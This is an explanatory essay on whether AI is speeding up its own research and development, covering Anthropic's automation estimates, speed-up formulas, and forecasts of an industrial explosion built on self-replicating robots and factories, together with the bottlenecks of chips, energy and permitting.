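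Another Anthropic test, closer to research, compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers at points where a project could go in different directions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. If that result holds up, AI is getting better at choosing experiments, the skill that would save the most computing power.

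In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. Like the other figures, the estimates are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

These two findings are easy to reconcile. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for the fact that people can move to the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then L people with unlimited computing power can achieve at most as much as

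L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

people could without AI. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and has to be below 1. With σ at 0.5 and α at 0.26, the limit is 1.8 times, which is still less than two. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so neither calculation is a strict limit on Anthropic.

The same formula shows why a small speed-up now is weak evidence about the future. With σ still at 0.5, the limit on the speed-up rises to 4 times when AI can do half of the tasks, 100 times at 90%, and 10,000 times at 99%, so most of the potential gain comes from automating the last few tasks. The formula assumes unlimited computing power, though, so chips could become the bottleneck long before people did.

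Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. In their main calculation r is 1, so tripling efficiency takes three times the research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to make research about three times as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research roughly 15% more productive.

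The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point adds 9%, so seven points would make research less than twice as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated. In a 2026 survey by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

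The 15% threshold depends on r, which is uncertain. Under the 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which the engineers' 9% would exceed. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort has grown faster than threefold a year. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

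In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat. Naam has no stake in showing that OpenAI's models do research well. If he is right, an AI can write much more code without getting better at the work that code is for. The scores might also be flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, in which case a model could become more helpful for months before its score rose.

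None of this evidence comes from a company with a fixed supply of chips. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks energy and chip shortages are unlikely to stall progress, because it sees no flattening so far. (Anthropic's own figure for the code is over 80%.) But the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by about 3.3 times a year, so we can infer little from a steady trend about what would happen if that growth stopped.

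An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can easily check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI could become extremely good at making programs run faster but improve slowly at planning clinical trials, because trials provide far less data to learn from. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover something with wider uses, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

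### From better software to more factories

Even a broad acceleration would leave the number of robots, power stations and laboratories unchanged at first. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe how AI could then transform physical production through another feedback loop, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
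2. Robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories can double in number about once a year.
3. Machines build things with atomic precision, and eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

Going from 10,000 capable robots to 10 billion, more than one for every person, takes about 20 doublings. That is about 20 years if the number doubles every year, but less than five months if it doubles every week.

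In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a discussion with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Davidson argues that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Better software requires new ideas, which get harder to find, whereas a robot factory can build a second factory from the same plans. If nothing else ran short, twice as many factories would build twice as many new ones.

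The first stage needs no robots, so it could begin soonest. An AI might watch through a camera on a worker's headset and tell her which bolt to tighten next. The tenfold estimate is hard to test. David Manheim objected that it relies on worker quality being normally distributed. If the best workers are many times better than average, he argued, instructions that brought everyone up to their level would achieve much more. That may be true of designing a factory, but the best bricklayer can't lay bricks a hundred times as fast as an ordinary one. The trial in which language models gave laboratory beginners no clear advantage suggests the estimate could also be too high, although those models couldn't watch the beginners work.

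The second stage depends on robots with far better manual skills than today's, and on automating the entire supply chain. A factory that makes every part of a robot except its motors can't double its output until the supply of motors doubles. The same is true of copper, electricity and chips. Three companies make most of the world's working-memory chips, which robots and data centres both need, and a new chip factory usually takes two to four years to build and equip. Power companies have recently had to wait several years for large gas turbines.

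Many of these delays come from people and organisations. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, so its setting accounts for very little of the time it takes to build a power station. Automated builders with enough machines might finish much sooner, and a doubling time of one year doesn't obviously conflict with any physical process. But the builders would still need land and permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion in three years.

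For the third stage, Davidson and Hadshar rely partly on biology, where many organisms reproduce in days or less. One reader objected that evolution doesn't find the best possible design, so machines might copy themselves faster than living things do. Organisms show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but learning how to build a machine that does it would take experiments on real materials.

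Current manufacturing could hardly support a robot population that doubled every week. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make because its layers have to be added one after another. After 13 weeks of weekly doubling, there would be 8,192 times as many robots as there are now, so factories would have to start making chips for all of them today. If the population doubled once a year, factories would have to plan for growth of only about 19% over the same 13 weeks.
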